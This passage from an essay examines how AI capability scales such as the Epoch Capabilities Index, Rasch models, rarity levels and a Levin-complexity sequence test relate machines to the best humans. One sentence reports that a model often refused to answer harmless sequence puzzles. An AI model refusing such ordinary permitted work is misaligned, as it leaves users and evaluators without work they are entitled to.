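The choice of curve hardly matters in the middle of the range, but it matters a great deal near the top. Going from 99% to 99.9% is about as large an improvement as going from 50% to 90% on the logistic curve, a little over half as large on the normal curve and 93 times as large on the Cauchy curve. The machine may make one error in 730 questions under the logistic curve, one in about 17,000 under the normal curve and one in 29 under the Cauchy curve. A system well above the best human would score close to 100% on any test that people can do, and the curves differ widely in that range.

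It is hard to tell from ordinary data which curve is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted both a logistic curve and a cut-off straight line to the same AI benchmark scores. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve for 86.4%, while another measure of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve. The two are practically interchangeable for predicting benchmark scores, but they differ for a threshold above the best human, where the logistic curve gives 99.86% and the straight line gives an impossible score.

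Harder questions can help show which curve is right. Suppose a machine scores 99% on some questions and the best human scores 90%, and both then answer harder questions with the same slope, on which the human scores 50%. The machine should score 92% on the harder questions under the logistic curve, 85% under the normal curve and 99% under the Cauchy curve, and a few hundred questions would be enough to tell these apart. But this method depends on knowing that the slopes are equal. In a two-parameter model, a different slope for the harder questions could explain any of the three results, and ruling that out would take more test-takers.

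### Whether Rasch scales are interval scales

Some psychometricians hold that data that fit the Rasch model yield a true interval scale. Their argument relies on the theory of conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Abilities can't be combined the way lengths can, by laying rods end to end. Luce and Tukey proved that differences in such a quantity can still be meaningful if two factors jointly produce a result and the results obey certain consistency rules.

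One such rule can be checked with Ana, Ben and a weaker test-taker, Cy. Suppose Ana does as well on hard questions as Ben does on medium ones, and as well on medium questions as Ben does on easy ones. If difficulty is simply subtracted from ability, Ana's advantage over Ben equals both the step from easy to medium and the step from medium to hard, so the two steps must be equal. Then if Ben does as well on hard questions as Cy does on medium ones, he should also do as well on medium questions as Cy does on easy ones. If he doesn't, no scale that subtracts difficulty from ability can fit. A major strength of the theory is that this check requires no assumption about the link function.

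Frederic Lord, one of the founders of IRT, argued in the 1970s that the ability scale is nevertheless a matter of choice. If we replace every ability and difficulty by its exponential, the Rasch formula becomes *s*/(*s* + *d*), where *s* is the new ability and *d* the new difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for the strengths of chess players, and it gives every answer the same probability as before.

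The threshold, however, depends on the scale. If the median human is at 0 and the best human is at 2 on the Rasch scale, a threshold set twice that gap above the best human is at 6. A machine at that level would correctly answer 98% of the questions that the best human gets right half the time. On the exponential scale, the two humans are at 1 and 7.4, the threshold is 20.2, and the machine would need to answer only 73% of those questions correctly.

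The Rasch scale is the only one, apart from changes of zero and unit, on which ability and difficulty combine by subtraction. That could be a reason to prefer it, but on the exponential scale they combine by division, and test answers can't show that subtraction is the better description.

The psychologist Joel Michell objected that psychometricians usually assume an ability is a quantity without testing whether it is one. He also described a paradox in the Rasch model. Removing error normally makes a measurement better, but in this model all the information about distances comes from the randomness in people's answers. If test-takers never slipped or guessed, each would pass every question below their ability and fail every question above it, and the data would show only the order of people and questions.

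*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that a carefully chosen set of AI benchmarks with equal slopes could form a Rasch scale with real intervals. It objects that the intervals would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing". It also describes an alternative, Mokken scaling, which assumes only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. This assumption is much safer, but the resulting scale gives only a ranking.

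For someone who cares about the odds of success on a stated kind of question, a Rasch scale that passes the consistency checks seems to justify defining distance in log-odds and measuring it, just as an Elo gap measures the odds of winning. It doesn't justify doing the same for mathematical or research ability in general, because nobody has shown that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in anything else.

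### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues set out its method in a paper that Google DeepMind funded, though Epoch AI runs the index independently. The equation is the two-parameter model again:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)),

where σ is the logistic curve, *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of AI model *m*, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's slope. Unlike ordinary IRT, which works with answers to individual questions, the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item and the average score on it as the chance of success. This let Ho and colleagues include many benchmarks for which nobody has published individual answers. It also means that splitting one benchmark into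 two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

The paper fits its scale to 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It sets the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the numbers to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

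An ECI value can be translated back into benchmark scores. In an early version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 had an ECI of 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 1% on a mock version of an American mathematics olympiad qualifier. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on the olympiad problems and 25% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. Each benchmark is informative over only part of the scale, and benchmarks with overlapping ranges connect the parts.

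As of September 2024, the best models still scored below 140. More recently, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top two places by November 2026. Because Epoch fits all results jointly, new ones can shift the scores of models already on the list.

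Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. In the fitted model, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. However, this is because the model uses a logistic curve, and Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

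One of these is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI model can complete. When Epoch launched the index, five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If the median professional scored 130 and the best human 140, adding twice the gap to the best human's score would put the threshold at 160. In time horizons, the best human would be at four times the median, and adding twice that gap would put the threshold at ten times the median, or an ECI of about 147. The 13-point difference is about a year of progress at the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 of their units a year.

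The index includes no human scores, so even the highest score on it does not measure distance above any human. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum value, but benchmarks become uninformative near 0% and 100%, so estimates at the top depend on a shrinking number of tests. Ho and colleagues found that the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks when few AI models do well on them, because most of the scores then lie on the flat bottom part of the curve.

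The top scores also have lopsided margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, as one would expect for a model that scores close to the ceiling of several tests.

### Benchmarks built around current models

The y-axis essay argues that the people who make benchmarks help determine how fast the index appears to rise. They design tests to separate the best current AI models from each other, and drop tests that have become too easy. If real progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements would produce large gains in score, and progress could look as fast as ever.

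The slopes in the ECI are supposed to correct for this. A benchmark that covers a narrow range gets a steep slope, so a large gain in score counts as a small gain in capability. But the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched, which is doubtful according to the essay. On every benchmark, whether it tests geography or programming, a rise from 22% to 37% would have to represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

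There is some evidence that the benchmarks themselves changed. According to the essay, those released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values that Epoch's software applies. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and points out that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The essay argues that part of the acceleration may still come from the tests, because many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

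Schools have a similar problem when they measure children's progress with different tests at different ages. Psychometricians join these tests into a single scale, a process called vertical scaling. According to the essay, the choice of method can compress or greatly enlarge the differences between older children. An index that joins benchmarks from different years could likewise distort distances at its upper end, where a superhuman system's lead over the best human would lie.

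Epoch defends the index mostly on practical grounds. No single benchmark covers both early and recent AI models, and the index's ranking of them broadly matches users' experience. The index also predicts results that weren't used to build it. In a test by Ho and colleagues, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

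The results are fairly robust. When Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the typical rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether AI companies had optimised for the benchmarks they publicise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about three index points) higher on those benchmarks than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

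Even the y-axis essay concedes that changing the link function would leave the overall picture much the same. The correlation between ECI scores and the models' simple ranks is about 0.97. This is reassuring for a chart of past progress, but it also means that the existing data would do little to reveal a wrong link function before someone extends the scale beyond the benchmarks.

### One ability or several

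A single number works only if those who do better on one kind of test tend to do better on the others. This holds fairly well among AI models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The exceptions differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image-based geography. Gemini models often showed the reverse.

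Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it in software, 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics. A definition that requires a system to exceed the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks would have to be applied to the system's weakest area, which an average can hide.

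A model that scores high on every benchmark might still not do a job well enough. Hong tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

Comparing people with machines is harder than comparing machines with each other. IRT assumes that, once ability and difficulty are accounted for, errors are random and independent. Jo and Wilson consider this reasonable for people but argue that current AI systems violate it systematically. The systems' answers can change with the wording or format of a question, the surrounding conversation and the settings used to generate text. A machine's estimated lead might therefore depend on how the testers phrased the questions, and asking more questions in the same style wouldn't remove the error.

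### Adding people to the scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, rebuilt the ECI to include people. Its model treats nine human tiers as additional test-takers. The tiers range from the average human to committees of experts, and include two for high-school students and one for top performers.

Human and AI scores were hard to fit on a single axis. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that were long difficult for AI models. But people with or working towards doctorates in other fields scored only 22% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Random guessing gives 25% on that test, and the best AI model got 94.6%. No single order of ability fits both results, so the Lab left eight benchmarks that are easy for humans out of its one-axis version.

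The full model keeps those benchmarks and estimates four abilities for every test-taker, which the Lab calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests). Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The full model predicted left-out scores far better than the one-axis model, raising their total log-probability by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33.

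The data alone were too sparse to determine the model. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. The Lab therefore constrained the model so that some tiers, such as domain experts, were at least as good on every ability as others, such as skilled generalists. It also assumed that new versions of an AI model tend to improve on earlier ones. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes.

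In the August 2026 results, the best AI models were 85% to 95% likely to be above each human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning, depending on the tier. The Lab cautions that the tests behind this axis reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic capabilities, the models had just reached the level of skilled generalists, who are capable but not specialists in the task. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average human but were still below experts. The fluid intelligence result may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes that test, found that the model solved 96% of the levels more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline.

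Four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. On the agentic axis, the tiers were an average of 2.7 units lower, which put the best models close to passing all of them. On fluid intelligence, the tiers were 0.7 units higher, which put the best models below the average human.

These tiers are too loosely defined for the gaps between them to serve as units for measuring superintelligence. Such units would be appealing because they put people and machines on one scale and cover several kinds of ability. A definition could then require, for instance, that a system exceed top performers by twice the gap between them and skilled generalists.

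The tiers are labels for groups that took different tests, not positions in one population. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist is one computer science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics and scored 40%, and the expert is one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90%. On FrontierMath, the committee of experts is about 40 people in several teams, who together solved 35% of the problems. These scores can't give a median or an SD, because nobody knows what share of any group would do better.

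The estimates for the best human are the least certain because the top-performer tier has only two scores, 94.4% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning puzzles) and 90% on GeoBench. The tier's position on the other abilities must come mostly from the model's assumptions.

Requiring the tiers to be in a certain order also creates gaps between them that aren't in the data. If you draw two numbers at random from the same bell curve and call the larger one the expert and the smaller one the generalist, the expert will be 1.13 SDs ahead on average, even though no one has been tested. The Lab's model is more complicated, but where it has few human scores, part of the gap between tiers will also come from the required order.

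Even with real scores, the gap between two tiers depends on the subject. In the main GPQA set, generalists scored 43% and experts 66.7% in biology, compared with 31% and 72% in chemistry. After correction for guessing and assuming equal slopes, the gap is 1.4 units in biology and 3.0 in chemistry, so the same rule would set a bar more than twice as far above the experts in chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, the generalists scored below random guessing. The logistic curve then gives no finite estimate of their ability, just as it gives none for a perfect score, and their gap to the experts is infinite.

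Giving all the tests to several hundred people from a stated reference group would solve some of these problems. Their answers would provide a median, a spread and a best performer, and researchers would no longer have to assume the order of the tiers. But a machine far more capable than these people would correctly answer nearly every question that any of them could. Placing it on the scale would require harder questions, and researchers would have to estimate their difficulty from other machines' results or by a method that needs no test-takers.

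## Scales based on rarity or on problem complexity

Two newer methods measure a task's difficulty without using the spread of human scores as a unit. One is based on how few people can do the task, and the other on how much searching it would take to find the answer. Both aim to rate a problem's difficulty before any person or machine has solved it, which IRT can't do.

### Levels of demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales for the demands that a text task makes. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and others cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale has a rubric describing levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o uses the rubric to assign each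 question a level.

GPT-4o annotated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. Five of the paper's authors also rated a sample of 900 annotations and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

An AI model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike an ECI score, this figure stays the same when researchers add new AI models to the data.

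Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they based levels on how many people can solve the tasks. Education statistics suggested that each step from elementary school to graduate study cuts the share of people who can answer the questions by a factor of about ten. They generalized this into a rule that roughly one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can solve a task at level *l*. One person in ten should manage level 2, and one in 10,000 level 5.

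The rubrics don't always follow this rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Only one person in 1,000 should pass a level 4 test, but most five-year-olds pass this one.

### Calibrating the levels to all of humanity

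Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with estimates. They define a question's level as

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that a randomly chosen living person would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, a question that half of humanity can answer is at level 0.3, and one that a single person in a million can answer is at level 6.

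The success rates came from five sources. PISA and TIMSS test schoolchildren in dozens of countries. ICAR is a free set of reasoning puzzles, and about 97,000 people, mostly students and mostly American, took part in its main validation study. UK Biobank gave 13 reasoning questions to 168,415 middle-aged and older adults. For ReliabilityBench, 189 people in Britain and the United States answered 401 questions.

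These data contain little information about rare ability. A sample of 189 people can't show that only one person in 10,000 would succeed. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are also multiple-choice. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so a four-option question is unlikely to be much above level 0.6, however difficult it is.

Romero and colleagues asked five language models to estimate the success rate for all of humanity from the rates of these groups. The prompt contains the question, a description of the group and the group's success rate, and tells the model to account for differences in age, schooling, health and so on. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links his steps per minute to the length of his pace. 19% of the pupils got it right, which would put it at level 0.7. The language model has to guess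 how many adults could do it, including those who left school decades ago and those who never went.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues couldn't check the estimates directly. Instead, they tested whether the models could predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its women or its older members. On ICAR, the models' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for simply assuming that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, their errors ranged from 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the simple assumption, and all five models' rankings of the questions by difficulty were less accurate than the ranking based on that assumption.

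On TIMSS, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the group of countries. The predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method is therefore "not randomly brittle". That seems right, but a scale meant to represent everyone has a serious problem if most people live outside the countries where it works, as they do here.

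The models' estimates for the world as a whole also differed. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates were off from the sample's actual success rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34. Such errors matter most for hard questions, because the level is a logarithm of the success rate. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes the level when 50% is mistaken for 47%, but changes it by 0.6 when 4% is mistaken for 1%.

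Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated shares with the ADeLe levels. Under the rule of thumb, the share of people who succeed should fall by a factor of ten with each extra level on every scale. Their fitted lines gave very different factors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those lines.

| ADeLe scale | Factor per level | Share who succeed at level 2 | Share who succeed at level 4 |
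|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 3.2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 70 |

A machine with an ability of 4 on every scale would perform at a level that one person in 60 reaches on one scale and one in 90,000 reaches on another. The factors are rough because each line is fitted to at most five averages. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, implying that more people would succeed at higher levels. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard questions.

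### Where rarity runs out

The world has about 8 billion people, and the base-10 logarithm of 8 billion is 9.9, so a question that exactly one living person can answer is at level 9.9. If nobody has any chance of answering a question, *p* is zero and the level is infinite. Changing the base only changes the number at which the scale ends. With the estimated factors, the scale would end at about level 6.6 for volume and 99 for spatial reasoning, ignoring any shift in the zero.

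Percentiles also stop at the best human, but a level based on probability can go slightly further. If only one person could solve a problem, and only one time in ten, *p* would be one in 80 billion and the level would be 10.9. Luck can produce much higher levels without any ability. A blind guess at a random 15-digit number succeeds once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts, which is level 15.

Apart from such cases, a high level has to refer to imagined people. At level 12, one person in a trillion would succeed, so we would expect to find only one such person in 125 populations the size of Earth's. Rubrics could describe harder tasks instead of counting people, and Zhou and colleagues mention adding questions at levels 7 and 8 for future systems. But once nobody can do the tasks, the share of people who succeed no longer determines how much harder each level is than the one before.

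### Is rarity a ratio scale?

Both papers describe their levels as a ratio scale. The formula −log *p* has a true zero, where everyone succeeds, and changing the base only changes the unit. But the meaning of the ratios is less clear. Lengths add when rods are laid end to end, and the closest equivalent here is combining two tasks into one. Suppose one person in ten can do the first task (level 1) and one in a hundred can do the second (level 2). If the two skills are unrelated, one person in 1,000 can do both, so the combined task is at level 3, the sum of the two levels. If everyone who can do the second can also do the first, one person in a hundred can do both, and the combined task is still at level 2. People who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others, so in practice the levels don't add.

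The ADeLe levels also have a problem with their zero. A task at level 0 on every scale demands nothing, so everyone should succeed at it. But the fitted line for spatial reasoning implies that 3.5% of people would, and the line for volume implies about 1,100%. Romero and colleagues stretch and shift the levels to match the estimates. Stretching only changes the unit, but shifting moves the zero, so the levels form an interval scale at best.

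Zhou and colleagues explain the ratios differently. They write that doubling a task's level halves the log-odds that a system will succeed. This conflicts with their own definition of a system's ability as the level at which its success rate is 50%. If the log-odds start above zero and keep halving, they never reach zero, so the success rate never falls to 50%.

The AI Futures Project's calculation gives a much lower threshold for superhuman research ability if it uses rarity instead of a bell curve. The project's rule requires a machine to exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and median researchers. If the top researcher is the best of 1,000, the bell curve puts that threshold at one person in 10<sup>20</sup>. On the base-10 rarity scale, the best of 1,000 is at level 3 and the median is at 0.3, so the threshold is level 8.4, or one person in 250 million. If the 1,000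 researchers were a random sample of humanity, about 30 people alive today would pass this test. Both calculations use only the researchers' ranks, but one treats SDs on a bell curve as equal steps and the other treats powers of ten as equal steps.

### Difficulty as the length of a search

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents a test, C-test ONE, whose unit doesn't depend on how many people succeed. Test-takers see the beginning of a sequence and give the next terms, as in many IQ tests. A sequence's difficulty depends on how much searching it would take to find the rule behind it.

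The measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine a program that looks for the rule by trying every possible one, starting with the shortest and gradually giving each more time to run. There are about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> rules that are ℓ bits long, so finding one that takes τ steps to run needs up to about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × τ steps. Levin's complexity is the base-2 logarithm of this number,

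*Kt* = ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> τ,

for whichever rule makes the sum smallest. Each extra bit doubles the search.

In earlier versions of the C-test, from around 2000, the rules were programs for a very simple computer with no knowledge of the world. In the new version, the rules are in ordinary language, and a small language model called the reference machine carries them out. The length of a rule depends on the probability the model assigns to its wording, given the first terms of the sequence. A wording with a probability of one in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. The running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes and generates while working out the answer.

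A language model can continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without being given a rule, so the sequence's difficulty is just the logarithm of the running time. The easiest sequences in the test have a difficulty of about 8 bits. A harder one begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, where each term is the first three letters of a month's reversed name, followed by the term's number. Without help, the main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, treated the letters as numbers and failed. Given the hint "Month names reversed", it correctly continued with enu6, ylu7 and tsu8.

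The hint accounts for 39.5 bits of the difficulty, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 800 billion. Qwen3-14B used 1,792 tokens, which adds log₂(1,792) = 10.8 bits. The total difficulty is 50.3 bits, or a search of up to 1.4 quadrillion steps.

A sequence can often continue in more than one reasonable way. The next letter after a, b, b, c, c could be c, if the third letter appears three times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. The test includes a sequence only if every rival rule the software considers requires clearly more bits than the intended one.

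### Results from twelve AI models

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 sequences. After all the checks, 51 remained that Qwen3-14B could continue correctly, with or without a description. Twelve AI models then had three attempts at each sequence and had to get all of the next five terms right.

Difficulty predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The six strongest models averaged 98% on sequences below 50 bits, 65% between 100 and 150 bits, and 19% above 190 bits. However, the number of characters in Gemini's original wording of the rule alone gave a correlation of −0.68. Leaving out the running time changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Levin's way of combining length and time is correct.

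A model's ability is again the point where its estimated success rate is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, that point is about 160 bits. Across the ten models that also have ECI scores, the two measures have a rank correlation of 0.76, which is encouraging but imprecise with so few models. One of the ten, Claude Fable 5.1, often refused to answer, and a substitute model seems to have supplied about two fifths of its replies.

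The test still has room above all twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate falls below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence is at 380. But only ten sequences fall in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, and with so few sequences, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### How far to trust the bits

Hernández-Orallo describes bits as a ratio scale and tests this by changing the reference machine. On a ratio scale, this change should multiply every ability by the same factor, and the results roughly matched that prediction. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large with the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, and about the same with Phi-4-reasoning. The fitted lines passed within 7 bits of zero. Two very weak models, with abilities near zero on every version, helped hold the lines there, but the results were still consistent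 with a common zero when these models were excluded.

This is better evidence for a ratio scale than either rarity paper provides. It is also slightly surprising, because it doesn't follow from the theory. The standard theorem establishes only that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most some fixed number of bits, which may be large.

Measurements of individual sequences differ between models much more than the models' abilities do. The reversed months measure 50 bits with Qwen3-14B but 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because the latter two models needed the whole rule spelled out. A sequence based on the pay grades of American military officers measures 66 bits with Qwen3-14B but only 8 with Phi-4-reasoning, which needed no hint.

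Every difficulty is also an upper bound, since a description that takes fewer bits may exist. For example, the software never tried the hint "Months reversed", which would have taken 1.5 fewer bits than the one it used. Other errors are probably larger. Two of the ten sequences above 190 bits have descriptions that contain whole tables of facts, and the six strongest models solved both on most attempts. The high difficulty of these two sequences seems to reflect facts that Qwen3-14B lacked.

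The difficulty assigned to a problem can also be too low. "The first byte of a standard hash" is a short description of a rule, but a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the rule can't be inferred from the sequence. The test excludes such rules only because its reference machine can't calculate them.

The hardest sequences also raise doubt about whether this kind of difficulty matters. One begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The colours are snooker balls in order of value. The number in the fourth term comes from multiplying 4 by the value of the brown ball, which is also 4, and squaring the result to get 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. If the result is even, it is halved. This sequence is at 303 bits, and none of the twelve models solved it. Solving it would show that a machine was extraordinarily good at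 recovering arbitrary rules, but not that it could choose a good experiment. Useful ideas can also be much simpler, such as the advice that doctors should wash their hands, which takes far fewer bits to state and has saved a great many lives.

### Human spread in bits

No humans took the test, so it doesn't yet show how far any machine is from the best human. In principle it could, if researchers gave the sequences to a stated reference group and found the difficulty at which each person succeeds half the time. Suppose the median person reached 40 bits and the best reached 120, a gap of 80 bits. A machine two gaps above the best human would reach 280 bits, and the test already has sequences that hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 160 bits, would be half a gap above the best human. Switching to Qwen3-8B would multiply all these bit figures by about 1.46, so GPT-5.6 Sol would still be half a gap above.

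As with chess ratings, the threshold would still depend on whether it is set using a quantity or its logarithm. Bits are the logarithm of the number of steps in a search, and the number of steps also has a true zero. In steps, the best person in this example is at 2<sup>120</sup>. Adding twice the gap roughly triples that number, which puts the threshold at only 121.6 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the threshold set in bits and far above the one set in steps. Levin's theory explains how bits relate to search, but it doesn't imply that each doubling of the search should count as an equal step in intelligence.

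Existing data on people probably can't supply the human figures. ICAR includes nine letter and number sequences, but sequences of this type can be as simple as 1, 3, 5, 7, which a language model can continue unaided. Sequences this simple would all be near the bottom of the scale, where differences in bits reflect little more than the reference machine's running time. Researchers would have to test people on the harder sequences, many of which rely on English words and Western general knowledge. For some, people would have to read 60 terms and then give the next five, so a low score might reflect impatience or a lack of pencil and paper.

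## Experiments that set AI systems and experts the same tasks

Nobody has yet given C-test ONE to people, but in a few other experiments skilled people and AI systems have worked on the same tasks under the same rules. This avoids the problem with chess engines, which are rated on a separate list from people. The results are in units that don't depend on how much people differ, such as hours of computing or hours of human work. Converting them to units of human spread would also require knowing how much the experts differed, which these experiments rarely report.

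### Research taste measured in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, namely how well someone designs experiments on a given problem and learns from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight machine-learning tasks secret so that AI models can't train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts good text in all nine languages.

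The person or AI model taking the test describes an experiment but never writes code. An AI assistant (Claude Opus 4.8) runs the experiment on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and writes a report. The test-taker reads the report and decides what to try next, continuing until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Everyone has the same assistant, so differences in the results should reflect the choice of experiments more than programming skill.

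A model's "compute multiplier" compares the chip time that an expert and the AI model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with the lower score, the comparison uses the time the expert took to reach that score. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and took geometric means over runs and then over tasks.

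Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models in the main comparison, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

### Who the best expert was

The multiplier compares Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. If all 24 had attempted every task, the best would on average be at the 96th percentile of the people they were drawn from, and 1.95 SDs above the mean if scores followed a bell curve. But there were only 24 human runs, or about three per task, and some tasks may have had only two. The best of three would on average be at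 the 75th percentile, and 0.85 SDs above the mean.

With so few experts, some of the human baselines are probably low. The chance that three randomly chosen experts are all below the median is one in eight, so over eight tasks we should expect at least one baseline that a median expert would have beaten. The chance that a group of three includes anyone from the top tenth is only 27%.

Luck also helps determine which attempt is best. If skill and luck contributed equally to the variation in scores, the winner of a group of three would on average be only 0.6 SDs above the mean in skill. Opus 5.5's result is an average over its runs, so it doesn't get the benefit of picking the luckiest run. The experts also had to get used to the format. A monitoring program rejected some of their experiments, mostly for leaving out details, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten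 hours of chip time.

The published interval does not account for chance in which experts were recruited. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the AI runs, but they treated the best human results as fixed. A different group of 24 experts could have produced a higher or lower baseline.

### Converting the result into human spread

TasteVal provides no SD for the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance but no individual scores. To see what the result could mean, we can assume that the experts' efficiency is lognormal and use a spread from another source. The first row of the table uses the estimate for AI researchers from the earlier lognormal example. The second uses the wider spread that Bertolotti and colleagues found in professors' overall productivity, which depends on more than taste.

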